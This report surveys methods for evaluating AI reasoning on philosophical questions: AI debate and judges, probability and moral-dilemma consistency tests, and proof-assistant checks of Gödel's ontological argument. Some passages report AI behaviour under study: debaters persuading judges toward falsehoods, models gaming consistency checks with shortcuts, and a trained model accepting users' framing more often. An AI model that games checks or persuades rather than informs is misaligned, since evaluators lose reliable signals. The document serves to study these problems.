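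Each debater, like the AI, spoke to participants without an opponent, which is closer to consultancy than to debate. The results therefore don't show that an AI opponent would fail to protect a judge, but they do suggest that even a champion human debater would struggle in the opponent's role unless the rules limited how much the AI could write. Khan and colleagues limited turns to 150 words, and Carro and colleagues to 100.

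People also have trouble learning to distrust a bad advisor. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five questions about subjects such as physics and probability with an AI assistant, which for some of them argued only for wrong answers. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the assistant 67% of the time if it was always right and 21% of the time if it was always wrong. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. People who consult an AI about philosophy never get such feedback.

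### A debate on free will

Two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, might argue about whether people have free will. Alice says they do, because people act freely when they act on their own reasons, even if earlier events determine what they do. Bob answers that nobody controls the distant past or the laws of nature, so if these determine our actions, we don't control our actions either. Alice says that this doesn't follow, because we would have acted differently if we had wanted to, and control requires nothing more. Bob replies that a woman with a paralyzing fear of dogs would also have stroked a dog if she had wanted to, but she was unable to want to.

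The debate has now narrowed to whether control requires that a person could have wanted something else given exactly the same past. To decide this, the judge has only their own sense of what control is, and differing senses of control are roughly what divided the two sides to begin with. In the vacation debate, the judge could look up how long it takes to get a passport, and in the prime-counting debate the judge could test a number. Irving and colleagues point out that two agents can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

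Without a known answer, researchers also cannot validate the judge directly. In the hidden-passage experiment, AI judges picked the right answer 76% of the time, which Khan and colleagues could measure only because they had the answer key. Suppose copies of one model debate free will many times, and Alice's side wins 76% of the time. This could mean that Alice is right, or that her view is easier to defend to that judge. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, make this objection to using debate on contested questions.

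*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) used subjective questions and recorded the models' beliefs before they debated. The models were more persuasive when they argued for those beliefs, and the researchers take this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the beliefs themselves can be wrong, and if a model had picked up a mistaken view of free will from its training text, this advantage would help it spread the mistake.

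Irving and colleagues themselves wondered whether people could be argued out of mistaken moral sentiments. They worried that if a debater opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, no reply may be enough to change the judge's mind. They also noted that many judgments require weighing several lines of evidence together, whereas a debate follows only one. This limitation seems especially serious in philosophy, where people often choose a theory because its problems seem less serious overall than a rival's, rather than because of a single decisive objection.

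### What an opponent can still catch

The free will debate was still useful, because the example of the woman and the dog is a serious problem for Alice's claim that control requires only that we would have acted differently if we had wanted to. A philosopher can accept this and still believe in free will, and many do. Cooper and colleagues define the questions in their dataset partly as ones where debating arguments can lead to progress, and they give free will as an example. If they are right, a debate can remove bad arguments even when its verdict on the main question means little.

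The bad Aunt Dahlia critique fooled Opus 4, but an opponent could have pointed out in one sentence that Premise 1 only reports a belief, and the judge could have confirmed this by rereading the premise. Elasky and colleagues found that critics help in cases like this, because the critic notices something the judge missed and the judge can check it.

An opponent can also point out rhetoric. If a debater invents statistics or hides a weak premise among 30 claims, its opponent can say that the studies don't exist or ask for a defense of the premise. Under the original rules, refuting one point is enough to win, and the judge can punish misleading statements even if the question remains open. A reader of a single essay gets none of this help. But accusations can be rhetoric too, and a judge who believes every accusation is no better off than one who believes every essay. The opponent helps most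 when it points to something the judge can verify, such as a misquotation or an inference that doesn't follow.

Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after each statement, a check that needs no answer key. If the opinion still swings back and forth at the end, the debate isn't working. The verdict then shouldn't count as evidence for either side, though a judge who does settle on an answer may still be wrong. The judge can also reward a debater for showing that the question can't be resolved in the available time. That may well be true of free will, but judges who reward the claim too easily will teach the agents to make it about everything.

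Henselmans and colleagues propose replacing the opponent with a standard set of questions. They identify the type of argument a model has used, such as an analogy or an appeal to consequences, and ask the questions that argumentation theorists list for that type. They tried this with nine models on 200 moral dilemmas. Two AI judges scored the defenses and agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defense had failed. The method caught defenses that relied on false premises or contradicted themselves, whichever moral theory the model favored. Both judges were among the nine models tested, so they may have shared some of the weaknesses they were supposed to find. A judge may not be needed to detect self-contradiction, because a program can sometimes compare two answers by a fixed rule.

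## Consistency tests

If an AI says that insects feel pain and, in a separate conversation, that they don't, at least one of the answers is wrong. A program can detect the contradiction without knowing which answer is wrong. Few contradictions are this obvious, so researchers often ask for probabilities and check whether they are consistent with each other.

### A bet that loses either way

Suppose an AI gives a probability of 0.6 to the claim that insects feel pain and 0.5 to the claim that they don't. If it acts on these numbers, it will pay $0.60 for a ticket that returns $1 if insects feel pain, and $0.50 for one that returns $1 if they don't. The pair costs $1.10, but exactly one ticket pays out, so the AI loses $0.10 either way. If the two probabilities had added up to less than 1, someone could have made a sure profit by buying both tickets from the AI. Nobody will ever pay out on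 such tickets, but the sure loss still shows that the two probabilities can't both be right.

An AI might assign a probability of 0.99 to the claim that insects feel pain and 0.01 to the claim that they don't. If each probability is the price of a bet that pays $1.00 when the claim is true, the pair costs $1.00 and pays back $1.00. The AI therefore passes whether or not insects feel pain, even though it was almost certain of a falsehood if they don't. An AI with the two probabilities reversed also passes. The test can therefore prove that there is a mistake somewhere, but passing it proves very little.

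### Checking a model that is better than its checkers

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed testing models for consistency when people can't judge individual answers because the model is better than they are at the task. The evaluator finds questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, then looks for cases where the model's answers violate that relation.

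Chess engines show that a system can be far better than people at a task and still contradict itself in ways a beginner would notice. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win. In a test on 200,000 random positions of this kind, Leela Chess Zero, which rates positions from -1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), gave equivalent boards ratings that differed by more than 0.05 for 20.2% of positions and by more than 0.5 for 0.09%. A search that targeted failures found up to nine times as many of the larger ones as random sampling did.

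The team also asked two language models for forecasts. The table shows how often the models broke each rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | What has to hold | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its opposite have probabilities that add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrasing | The same question in other words gets the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
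| Monotonicity | Some forecasts can only move one way, e.g. a sprint record can't get slower | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation in the models' answers explained less than a fifth of the strong paraphrasing violations. GPT-4 was much better than its predecessor on three of the checks but hardly better on the most complicated one.

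*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to ten checks and scored each violation by the profit it would guarantee a bettor. A violation counted as a failure if that profit was at least as large as in the 0.6 and 0.5 example. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, failed the negation check on 58% of questions from prediction websites and 52% of questions based on news articles. Its failure rates across all ten checks ranged from 18% to 66%. These rates aren't comparable with those in the table because the threshold was stricter.

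Because the events had already happened, the team could also test whether more consistent models forecast more accurately. Overall they did, but the strength of the link depended on the check. One check requires that the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, equal the probability of both. Violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error on one set of questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and -0.36, so models that violated the rule more tended to forecast slightly better on the news questions. The team tested only a handful of models, and adds that better models may simply be better at both consistency and forecasting.

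In philosophy, nobody could run the comparison that separated the useful checks from the useless ones. An evaluator might hope that checks that work for elections also work for ethics, but could not confirm it.

### Moral dilemmas in other words

Most consistency tests on philosophical questions use moral dilemmas. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas, and varied the wording in follow-up studies. Most models leaned toward answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the question asked about the opposite course of action. The models also preferred inaction. Both biases persisted in everyday dilemmas, where PsyPost reports that human participants showed neither. Cheung and colleagues found some evidence that both biases come from the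 fine-tuning that turns a language model into a chatbot.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, measured the effect in ten recent models with 1.35 million questions about 20 dilemmas. A model with a settled view should give opposite answers when asked whether it approves of an action and whether it opposes it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning did worst. With "yes" listed first, it endorsed an action 91 percentage points less often when endorsing it meant saying "yes" than when it meant saying "no". Based on Huang's separate estimates for the word and its position, the gap would be about 49 points with "no" listed first. Fewer of this model's answers were usable than planned, but an effect this large is unlikely to be an accident.

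GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning looked almost perfectly consistent on the same test. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, the model showed a strong bias (0.42 out of a maximum of 1) toward whichever answer affirmed the question. Perhaps the model passed the original test because a bias toward the word "no" canceled this one out.

Huang found the models more consistent in other formats. When they rated each course of action on a numerical scale, their ratings were fairly similar across 24 wordings of the request. When they stated a decision in their own words and a second model transcribed it, the decisions mostly matched the ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87. So the models had reasonably stable leanings, which the yes-or-no format distorted. An evaluator who used only that format would have wrongly concluded that the models had no view.

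Other studies find the same unevenness, which makes a model's consistency hard to sum up in one number. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral judgments. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), four models were fairly stable under superficial edits to everyday disputes, but changed their verdicts a great deal when the point of view shifted. According to *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), a model can be steady under paraphrase and still reverse its stance when the question contains a negation.

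### Professional philosophers

It would be unfair to hold the effects of order and wording against the models if people who are good at philosophy show them too. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes the question of whether these effects are larger in models than in people as unsettled, which is more cautious than Cheung and colleagues' conclusion.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of the cases affected professional philosophers' moral judgments about as much as other people's. They tried to eliminate the effect in a larger study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, with 497 philosophers and 921 people with graduate degrees in other fields. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people. A safe program saves 200 of them, and a risky one has a one-in-four chance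 of saving everybody. Among the philosophers, 79% chose the risky program when the options were described by how many would die, and 32% chose it when the same options were described by how many would be saved. In the other group, the figures were 83% and 43%.

The order of the cases also affected judgments. Ethics specialists compared diverting a runaway boxcar, so that it kills one person instead of five, with pushing or dropping somebody into its path. Of those who saw the diversion first, 26% rated the two acts as morally equal, compared with 56% of those who saw it last. Making participants wait and asking them to consider other ways of describing the case didn't reduce the effect, and neither did familiarity with the problems. The Daily Nous guest post *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* says that later studies have confirmed the order effects.

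The philosophers' 47-point swing is about half of Sonnet 4.5's, but the tasks differed too much for the comparison to be very informative. Approving and opposing are obvious opposites, whereas it takes some thought to see that saving 200 of 800 people means letting 600 die.

Comparing philosophers with everybody else is more useful, because it suggests that the test misses a relevant skill. Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention earlier research in which philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments and evidence much better than comparison groups. If so, an AI could also have this skill and still do badly when the order or framing of a dilemma changes. Before publishing, philosophers also usually compare their first reaction to a case with their reactions to other cases, and revise when two of them conflict. The model couldn't do this with Huang's questions, because each one began a new conversation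 in which it couldn't see its other answers. A better test of philosophical competence might show an AI its own contradiction and then check whether its revised views hold up on new cases.

### Two boxes and two kinds of question

Decision theory provides cleaner test cases than moral dilemmas do, because its rival theories are precise enough to give definite recommendations. In Newcomb's problem, a clear box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take only the closed box or both boxes. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put the million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone.

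Evidential decision theory recommends the act with the highest expected value, conditional on your doing it. Taking only the closed box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so it recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory considers only what the act can cause. The money is already in the closed box or it isn't, and either way taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more, so it recommends taking both.

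*A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) separates capability questions, which have an uncontroversially correct answer, from attitude questions, on which decision theorists disagree. For a given problem, "What does causal decision theory recommend?" is a capability question, and "What should you do?" is an attitude question. The separation matters because a model could know causal and evidential decision theory perfectly and still choose the wrong one, or pick the right act without understanding either.

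Separating the two also allows a stricter consistency test. An AI might say that evidential decision theory is true, correctly work out that it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and then take both. A program can detect this contradiction from three multiple-choice answers, without anyone knowing which theory is true.

Oesterheld and colleagues found that attitudes differed a lot between models but were consistent across types of question, which suggests that the models weren't answering at random. More capable models also tended to favor evidential decision theory. This may not be evidence for the theory, because something other than better reasoning could have produced the preference. Capable models have a lot else in common, including much of their training text.

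### Is consistency only another kind of plausibility?

A consistency check does not itself test plausibility. If an AI gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two opposite questions, they sum to 1.1 rather than 1, however well it argues for each. In the exchange about training AI to sound plausible, the commenter who disagreed with Dai overlooked this in counting consistency checks as one more test of plausibility. But a person still has to judge that the two questions are opposites.

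Deciding how two claims are logically related is sometimes trivial, as with a claim and the same claim preceded by "it is not the case that". Paraphrases are harder. In one pair from Fluri and colleagues, the questions are whether Cavendish bananas' share of exports will fall below 50% "by 2035" or "before 2035", and on a strict reading these could differ by a year. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand but admit that they may have missed some bad ones. Paleka and colleagues used a language model to reject pairs that weren't true negations.

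In ethics, deciding which answers count as inconsistent can be as controversial as the question under test. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, wrote 218 pairs of dilemmas to detect a bias toward inaction. In one pair, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend is waiting for your word, and you are asked whether you will have them do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and you are asked whether you will stop them. Someone who answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second, and Lee and colleagues count this as bias. Across eight models, the rate of this bias ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma-3-12B. The team chose scenarios that would elicit the bias, and the average rate was 30%, compared with 12% in a sample of the scenarios it had left out.

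A utilitarian would agree that the two "no" answers conflict, because on that view only the outcome for the deer matters. But many moral philosophers distinguish between bringing about a death and failing to prevent one. A person with this view could consistently decline both to order the killing and to interfere with it. So the score partly measures how far a model shares the test's assumption about a disputed question in ethics.

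Even the disease scenario is open to dispute. Schwitzgebel and Cushman discuss David Mandel's suggestion that people may read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200" and "600 will die" as "at least 600", which would make it rational to switch programs. They reply that the same wording should then have had the same effect in the second scenario participants read, but answers there moved closer to an even split. They allow that some other reading might make the responses rational.

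The check is still judge-independent, because the evaluator decides which questions are equivalent before seeing any answers. The AI can't improve its score by being persuasive, just as it can't when graded against Wen and colleagues' answer key.

Consistency tests are harder to score when an AI fails one and then defends its answers. Suppose it answers "no" twice about the deer and explains well why ordering a killing differs from allowing one. An evaluator who is convinced and drops the pair has become a judge, and a more persuasive AI would get more pairs dropped. But ignoring the explanation may penalize the AI for noticing a real distinction, and noticing such distinctions is a large part of what philosophers do.

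One way around this is to ask the AI beforehand whether the two questions must have the same answer, and then compare its answers with that reply. If it says they must and then answers them differently, it has contradicted itself, whatever the truth about acts and omissions. It could avoid contradicting itself by denying that any two questions are equivalent, so the test would need to include some pairs whose equivalence nobody disputes. If someone has written a whole theory down as axioms, a program can look for a contradiction without using pairs of questions, as one did with Gödel's original axioms for the existence of God.

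### Training on the check

An AI rewarded for consistency can learn to be consistent in ways unrelated to being right. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrasing checks. By their formulas, it passes seven of the ten checks. It fails, for example, the check that the probability of A and B together equals the probability of A times the probability of B given A, since 50% times 50% is 25%.

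They also built a forecaster that asked GPT-4o-mini related questions, such as an event and its negation, and replaced the answers with a consistent compromise. The forecaster became more consistent on the checks they had used to build it, but it didn't reliably do better on other checks or make more accurate forecasts. Fluri and colleagues had seen something similar when they prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrasing violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

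The insect example shows why the gain in accuracy can be so small. A forecast's Brier score, where lower is better, is the squared difference between its probability and the truth value, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one.

| Probabilities for the claim and its negation | Total error if the claim is true | Total error if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.50 (inconsistent) | 0.410 | 0.610 |
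| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.0002 | 1.9602 |

Removing the contradiction with the smallest possible change lowers the error by 0.005 whether or not insects feel pain. This improvement requires no knowledge of insects, but it is tiny compared with the difference between being right and being wrong. The pair 0.99 and 0.01 also passes the check, but it could greatly lower or greatly raise the error, depending on whether insects feel pain. Training on the check doesn't favor one consistent pair over another.

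The small model trained through practice in moral argument in *Consistency Is Not Validity* may be an example of this in ethics. After training, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict on 6.6% of ambiguous dilemmas, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at choosing the right moral for a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted the user's framing of a problem 7.5% of the time, up from 5.2%. When given the same dispute from each side, it agreed with the narrator about as often as before training. Agreeing with both sides is a contradiction that reordering the options doesn't reveal. When the model graded arguments, changing their order also flipped its choice more often than before training.

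Training rewarded good arguments, so it didn't target consistency directly. The result does show that the usual measure of consistency can improve while moral judgment doesn't. The team suggests that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict takes the easiest available premise, which is the one in the user's question.

Developers who want to train for consistency could keep some of the checks secret, or choose them at random from a large collection. Paleka and colleagues also suggest having an adversary look for the checks the AI is most likely to fail. This would make shortcuts such as answering 50% to everything much less useful. But it wouldn't catch an AI that is fully consistent in following the wrong decision theory.

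## Machine-checked versions of Gödel's argument for God

A proof assistant can check a whole argument, from its axioms to its conclusion, whereas a consistency test looks for conflicts between separate answers. In *Universal Reasoning, Rational Argumentation and Human-Machine Interaction* (2017), the computer scientist Christoph Benzmüller traces the idea of checking arguments this way to Leibniz, who imagined two philosophers settling a dispute by sitting down at an abacus and saying "Let us calculate". One of the best-studied attempts concerns an argument for God's existence that the logician Kurt Gödel sketched in 1970.

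### Gödel's argument

In Gödel's argument, some properties are positive, and a being is God-like if it has all of them. Such a being is possible. Existing necessarily, rather than by chance, is a positive property, so a God-like being would exist necessarily. If it is possible that a being exists necessarily, then it does exist necessarily.

Gödel stated this in modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. A claim is necessary at a possible world if it is true at every world accessible from that world, meaning every world that is possible relative to it. A claim is possible if it is true at one or more of those worlds. In the table, P(Y) means that property Y is positive, □ means "necessarily", and NE is necessary existence.

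| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | Having two positive properties together is a positive property | P(Y) and P(Z) → P(Y and Z) |
| Either-or | For every property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both | exactly one of P(Y), P(not-Y) |
| Stability | Positive properties are necessarily positive | P(Y) → □P(Y) |
| Existence | Necessary existence is positive | P(NE) |
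| Entailment | Whatever a positive property entails is positive | P(Y) and (Y ⇒ Z) → P(Z) |

In a footnote, Gödel extended the conjunction axiom to "any number of summands", so that it covers more than two properties at once. The axioms also depend on four definitions:

- Y entails Z (Y ⇒ Z) if, necessarily, everything that has Y has Z.
- A being is God-like if it has every positive property.
- Y is an essence of x if Y entails every property that x has.
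- x has necessary existence if, for each essence of x, there is necessarily something that has it.

The first step is to show that a God-like being is possible. If nothing could have a certain positive property, that property would entail every other one, because there could be no counterexample. The entailment axiom would then make every property positive, which the either-or axiom rules out. So each positive property could belong to something. Being God-like means having all the positive properties, so by the conjunction axiom it is positive too, and therefore something could be God-like.

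Now suppose a God-like being exists at some world. All its properties are positive, because if one weren't, its negation would be positive, and the being would have the negation instead. These properties are still positive at every accessible world, so anything God-like there has them too. Being God-like therefore entails every property the being has, so being God-like is its essence. Since the being also has necessary existence, something is God-like at every accessible world.

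If a God-like being is possible, then some world accessible from ours has one, and so does every world accessible from that world. If accessibility is symmetric, meaning that it always runs in both directions, then our world is accessible from that one and also has a God-like being. By the same reasoning, so does every world accessible from ours.

### The contradiction that LEO-II found

LEO-II is an automated theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs without a person guiding each step. As Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2019), in *Computer Science and Metaphysics*, report, it discovered that Gödel's 1970 axioms and definitions contradict each other, which philosophers had missed. The trouble is that the definition of essence doesn't require x to have the property that is supposed to be its essence. This leads to a contradiction in five steps:

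1. Consider the property of not being identical to oneself. Nothing could have it, so it entails every property.
2. An essence of x is any property that entails all of x's properties, so this empty property is an essence of everything.
3. If x had necessary existence, something would have to have the empty property at every accessible world. Nothing ever has it, so nothing has necessary existence.
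4. Necessary existence is therefore also a property that nothing could have, so it too entails every property.
5. Necessary existence is positive, so by the entailment axiom every property is positive. But then self-identity and its negation are both positive, which the either-or axiom forbids.

Step 3 doesn't apply at a world from which no world is accessible, because anything is trivially true "at every accessible world" there. But every entailment is also trivially true there, so every property is again positive and the same contradiction follows.

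LEO-II found the empty property by what Kirchner and colleagues call "blind-guessing", trying out properties without any insight into essences. This hardly matters for the result, because anyone can check the five steps. Even a reader who found Gödel's definitions sensible has to give up some part of the 1970 version. Its contradictory axioms imply every claim, including that God doesn't exist, so they don't support its conclusion.

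The logician Dana Scott had already repaired the definition when he copied out Gödel's notes. In his version, Y is an essence of x only if x has Y, so the empty property isn't an essence of anything. Benzmüller (2026), in *Proofs Without Nominals*, points out that Gödel had included this requirement in one of his earlier versions. The omission may therefore have been accidental, but no prover could establish that.

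### Scott's version and modal collapse

Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo used two proof assistants, Isabelle/HOL and Coq, to verify that the conclusion of Scott's version follows from its axioms. They also identified which axioms were unnecessary and which assumptions about accessibility the argument required. Similarly, when Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta gave a prover the three premises of their reconstruction of Anselm's medieval argument for God, the prover derived the conclusion from just one of them.

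Scott's axioms also imply that every truth is a necessary truth, a problem called modal collapse that the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel noticed in the 1980s. Suppose it is raining in Vienna. Then a God-like being has the trivial property of being such that it is raining in Vienna. Being God-like is that being's essence, so being God-like entails this property. Every accessible world contains a God-like being, which must have the property, so it is raining in Vienna in all of them. The same reasoning applies to every other truth, including truths about what people choose. Kirchner and colleagues remark that one might conclude there is no free will.

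Philosophers disagree about how bad this is. Srećko Kovač argues from Gödel's texts that Gödel intended the collapse. Others have changed the axioms to avoid it. C. Anthony Anderson kept only half of the either-or axiom, so a property and its negation can't both be positive, but neither has to be. He had to redefine essence and God-likeness to make the argument valid again, and his version allows several God-like beings that differ only in their neutral properties. Melvin Fitting in effect restricted positivity to properties that the same individuals have at every world, so if honesty were positive in this sense, no honest person could have been dishonest.

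Nitpick, a program in Isabelle/HOL, looks for countermodels, which are small imaginary situations where the axioms are true and a claim is false. It confirmed that modal collapse doesn't follow in Anderson's or Fitting's version, while other programs confirmed that the main theorem still follows. The software can therefore establish what each amendment preserves and gives up, but not whether accepting several slightly different gods is better than losing free will.

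### A paradox in a theory of abstract objects

Proof assistants can also expose faults in much larger philosophical theories. In Zalta's theory of abstract objects, an object can have a property in two ways. Ordinary objects exemplify properties in the usual sense. Abstract objects can also encode properties, which means the properties are part of what makes the object the one it is. Sherlock Holmes, for instance, encodes being a detective but doesn't exemplify it, because he never actually worked as one. For any condition on properties, the theory has an abstract object that encodes exactly the properties that meet it.

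This permissiveness can lead to a contradiction. Let F be the property of encoding some property that one doesn't exemplify, and take an abstract object that encodes only F. If the object exemplifies F, then it encodes some property that it doesn't exemplify. That property must be F, since the object encodes no other, so the object doesn't exemplify F. If the object doesn't exemplify F, then it encodes a property that it doesn't exemplify, so it does exemplify F.

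Zalta knew about this paradox and had banned formulas about encoding from the definitions of complex properties. When Daniel Kirchner represented the theory in Isabelle/HOL, he found that the ban didn't cover such formulas inside descriptions of the form "the object such that ...", so the paradox could arise again. To fix this, the theory no longer assumes that every expression picks out a property. It now permits the problematic expressions, but the paradoxical ones pick out nothing.

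Zalta, who invented the theory, coauthored the report on this work, so he accepted the correction. Few philosophical criticisms end in such agreement. The theory's formality helped, because it gave Kirchner explicit rules to test. A critic of an ordinary essay would first have had to argue about what its author meant.

### Three open questions

In a 2025 article, Benzmüller and Scott left three questions open about Gödel's argument. They mainly wanted to know whether the argument needs symmetry, which lets us infer that if there is a God-like being at some other possible world, there is one at ours. The questions therefore concern S4, a modal logic in which every world is accessible from itself and any world accessible in two steps is also accessible in one, but accessibility need not run in both directions.

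- Suppose we add Scott's missing requirement to Gödel's definition of essence. If a God-like being is possible, does one necessarily exist?
- Suppose we instead repair the argument by stipulating that an empty property entails nothing. Does the same conclusion hold, and can a thing have two different essences? (The part about essences was open even with symmetry.)
- Suppose we use Scott's axioms, but derive the claim that being God-like is positive from the general conjunction axiom instead of assuming it. Does a God-like being necessarily exist?

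In a talk in Berlin in July 2026, Benzmüller suggested that current AI systems might help to settle the questions. He took them up again afterwards and within a day had proofs that answered the S4 questions. Under the general conjunction axiom, a God-like being exists necessarily in all three versions, and in the second version nothing has two different essences. The proofs don't need symmetry or any other assumption about accessibility.

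He worked continuously with Anthropic's Claude to develop parts of the Isabelle/HOL formalization and all of a second formalization in Lean 4. Under his direction, Claude also helped with a proof-auditing program and with drafting the article, and he checked and revised every claim. He says the key step was found by hand after the automated provers had stopped. The article is therefore good evidence that an expert can use an AI assistant to produce checked results about a philosophical argument, but weak evidence that Claude could have answered the questions alone.

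Benzmüller proved every theorem in both proof assistants, so an error in one system's proof checker would go unnoticed only if it recurred in the other. The countermodels rely mostly on Nitpick, which has no equivalent in Lean 4.

### A proof from no properties at all

The first answers were correct but unconvincing. They relied on the formal version of Gödel's footnote about "any number of summands". Under that version, a property is positive if it is necessarily equivalent to having all the properties in some collection of positive properties. The formal axiom allows that collection to be empty. Everything trivially has all the properties in an empty collection, just as everyone without children has visited all of their children this week.

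The collection may also change from world to world, and the proof exploits both facts:

1. Suppose that no God-like being exists at our world.
2. Choose a collection that is empty wherever there is no God-like being. Wherever there is one, the collection contains both being God-like and not being God-like.
3. At worlds without a God-like being, everything has all the properties in the collection, since it is empty. At worlds with one, nothing has them all, since nothing can be both God-like and not God-like.
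4. Having all the properties in the collection is therefore necessarily equivalent to being such that no God-like being exists.
5. The collection is empty at our world, so all its members there are trivially positive. By the conjunction axiom, being such that no God-like being exists is a positive property.
6. This property entails not being God-like, so not being God-like is positive.
7. But being God-like is positive too, which contradicts the either-or axiom. So a God-like being does exist at our world.

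The same argument works at every world, so the accessibility assumptions don't matter. Unlike Gödel's proof, this one never moves from one world to another. Anyone who thinks a conjunction needs at least one conjunct will reject step 5, and the proof fails without it.

Benzmüller has another reason to think the axiom is too strong. In Gödel's argument, the entailment axiom is needed to show that a God-like being is possible. If the conjunction axiom covers collections with no members or only one, it yields this result with only the either-or axiom to help. He therefore tried five readings of the conjunction axiom. For the version with Scott's definition of essence, the readings lead to different answers:

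| Collections the axiom covers | Does possible existence imply necessary existence in S4? |
|---|---|
| Any collection | Yes |
| At least one property | Yes |
| At least two different properties | Yes |
| Any collection whose members are also positive at every accessible world | No |
| At least two different properties, also positive at every accessible world | No |

He recommends requiring at least two different properties. The answers to the first and third questions then stay the same but no longer depend on an empty collection.

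The second question is harder because the restricted axiom no longer guarantees that a God-like being is possible in that version. There is a countermodel with one world where nothing actually exists. Benzmüller makes this possibility a theorem again by changing the repair so that the ban on empty properties applies only within the definition of essence. Everything then follows, but he says this is a new theory that he and Scott hadn't asked about.

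The restriction also achieves less than it seems to. Björn Lindheim, using a system of AI agents built on Claude Opus 5.5, proved that the restricted and unrestricted axioms are equivalent, given the other axioms, in the first version and the amended second version. The conclusion about empty collections that readers found objectionable therefore still holds in both versions. To avoid it, they have to question the other axioms too, not just part of the conjunction axiom.

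### Terms that modal logic can't express

Benzmüller didn't circulate the first proofs immediately, because they also seemed to use expressions that don't belong to modal logic. Isabelle/HOL has no built-in modal logic, so he represents it in a richer language, higher-order logic. A proposition becomes a function that gives "true" or "false" for each world. A function that gives "true" for only one world works as a name for that world, and logicians call it a nominal. The modal language of Gödel's argument has no names for worlds, but a proof in higher-order logic can use a nominal that doesn't appear in the final theorem.

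This can change what is provable. In one model, each world is an infinite series of coin tosses, and every proposition is about only finitely many of them. No proposition is true at exactly one world, because worlds that agree on those tosses can differ on others. The modal language can express the claim that every world has a proposition true only there, which is false in this model. Yet Isabelle/HOL proves it immediately with a nominal. The proof is correct for the richer language, but the result is not a theorem of the modal logic.

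To find such cases, Benzmüller built a detector for each proof assistant. Each one reads the stored record of a proof, lists the terms that the proof substitutes for variables over properties and propositions, and compares them with a grammar of the modal language. He ran the Isabelle/HOL detector on all 427 facts in the files for his article with Scott. None of them used a nominal, and the detector certified 313 outright. The other 114 contained terms that the automated provers or the software library had introduced. Each of these 114 also has an explicit proof that passes the check.

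The detector also flagged one of his new proofs, about the possible existence of a God-like being in a further version of the argument. He looked for a replacement and found a simpler proof within the modal language. It showed that the result does not need symmetry, which corrected a footnote in the earlier article.

However, the detector needed several corrections. An earlier version certified 403 of the 427 facts because it overlooked many of the auxiliary results that the provers had left behind. Lindheim also proved the claim about single-world propositions with a nominal in a position that neither detector examined, so both accepted a proof they should have rejected. Benzmüller had conjectured that nobody could exploit a gap of this kind. He closed the gap, found that a nominal could still go undetected elsewhere, and now relies on a stricter check of the whole proof.

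The audit does worse than the proofs it audits on the timing question from the start of the report. The rules Isabelle/HOL and Lean 4 use to accept proofs were fixed long before these proofs existed, but the detector's rules changed after people had seen its results. Benzmüller also calls the choice of which positions to count "a judgement and not a theorem". The corrections reduced the number of certified facts, which is reassuring because someone adjusting the rules to flatter the earlier article would presumably have raised it.

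### From Gödel's words to axioms

When a proof assistant accepts a proof, we can be very confident that the conclusion follows from the axioms as entered. But the program doesn't check whether the axioms are true. One could reasonably doubt the either-or axiom, for example, on the grounds that neither being left-handed nor not being left-handed is positive.

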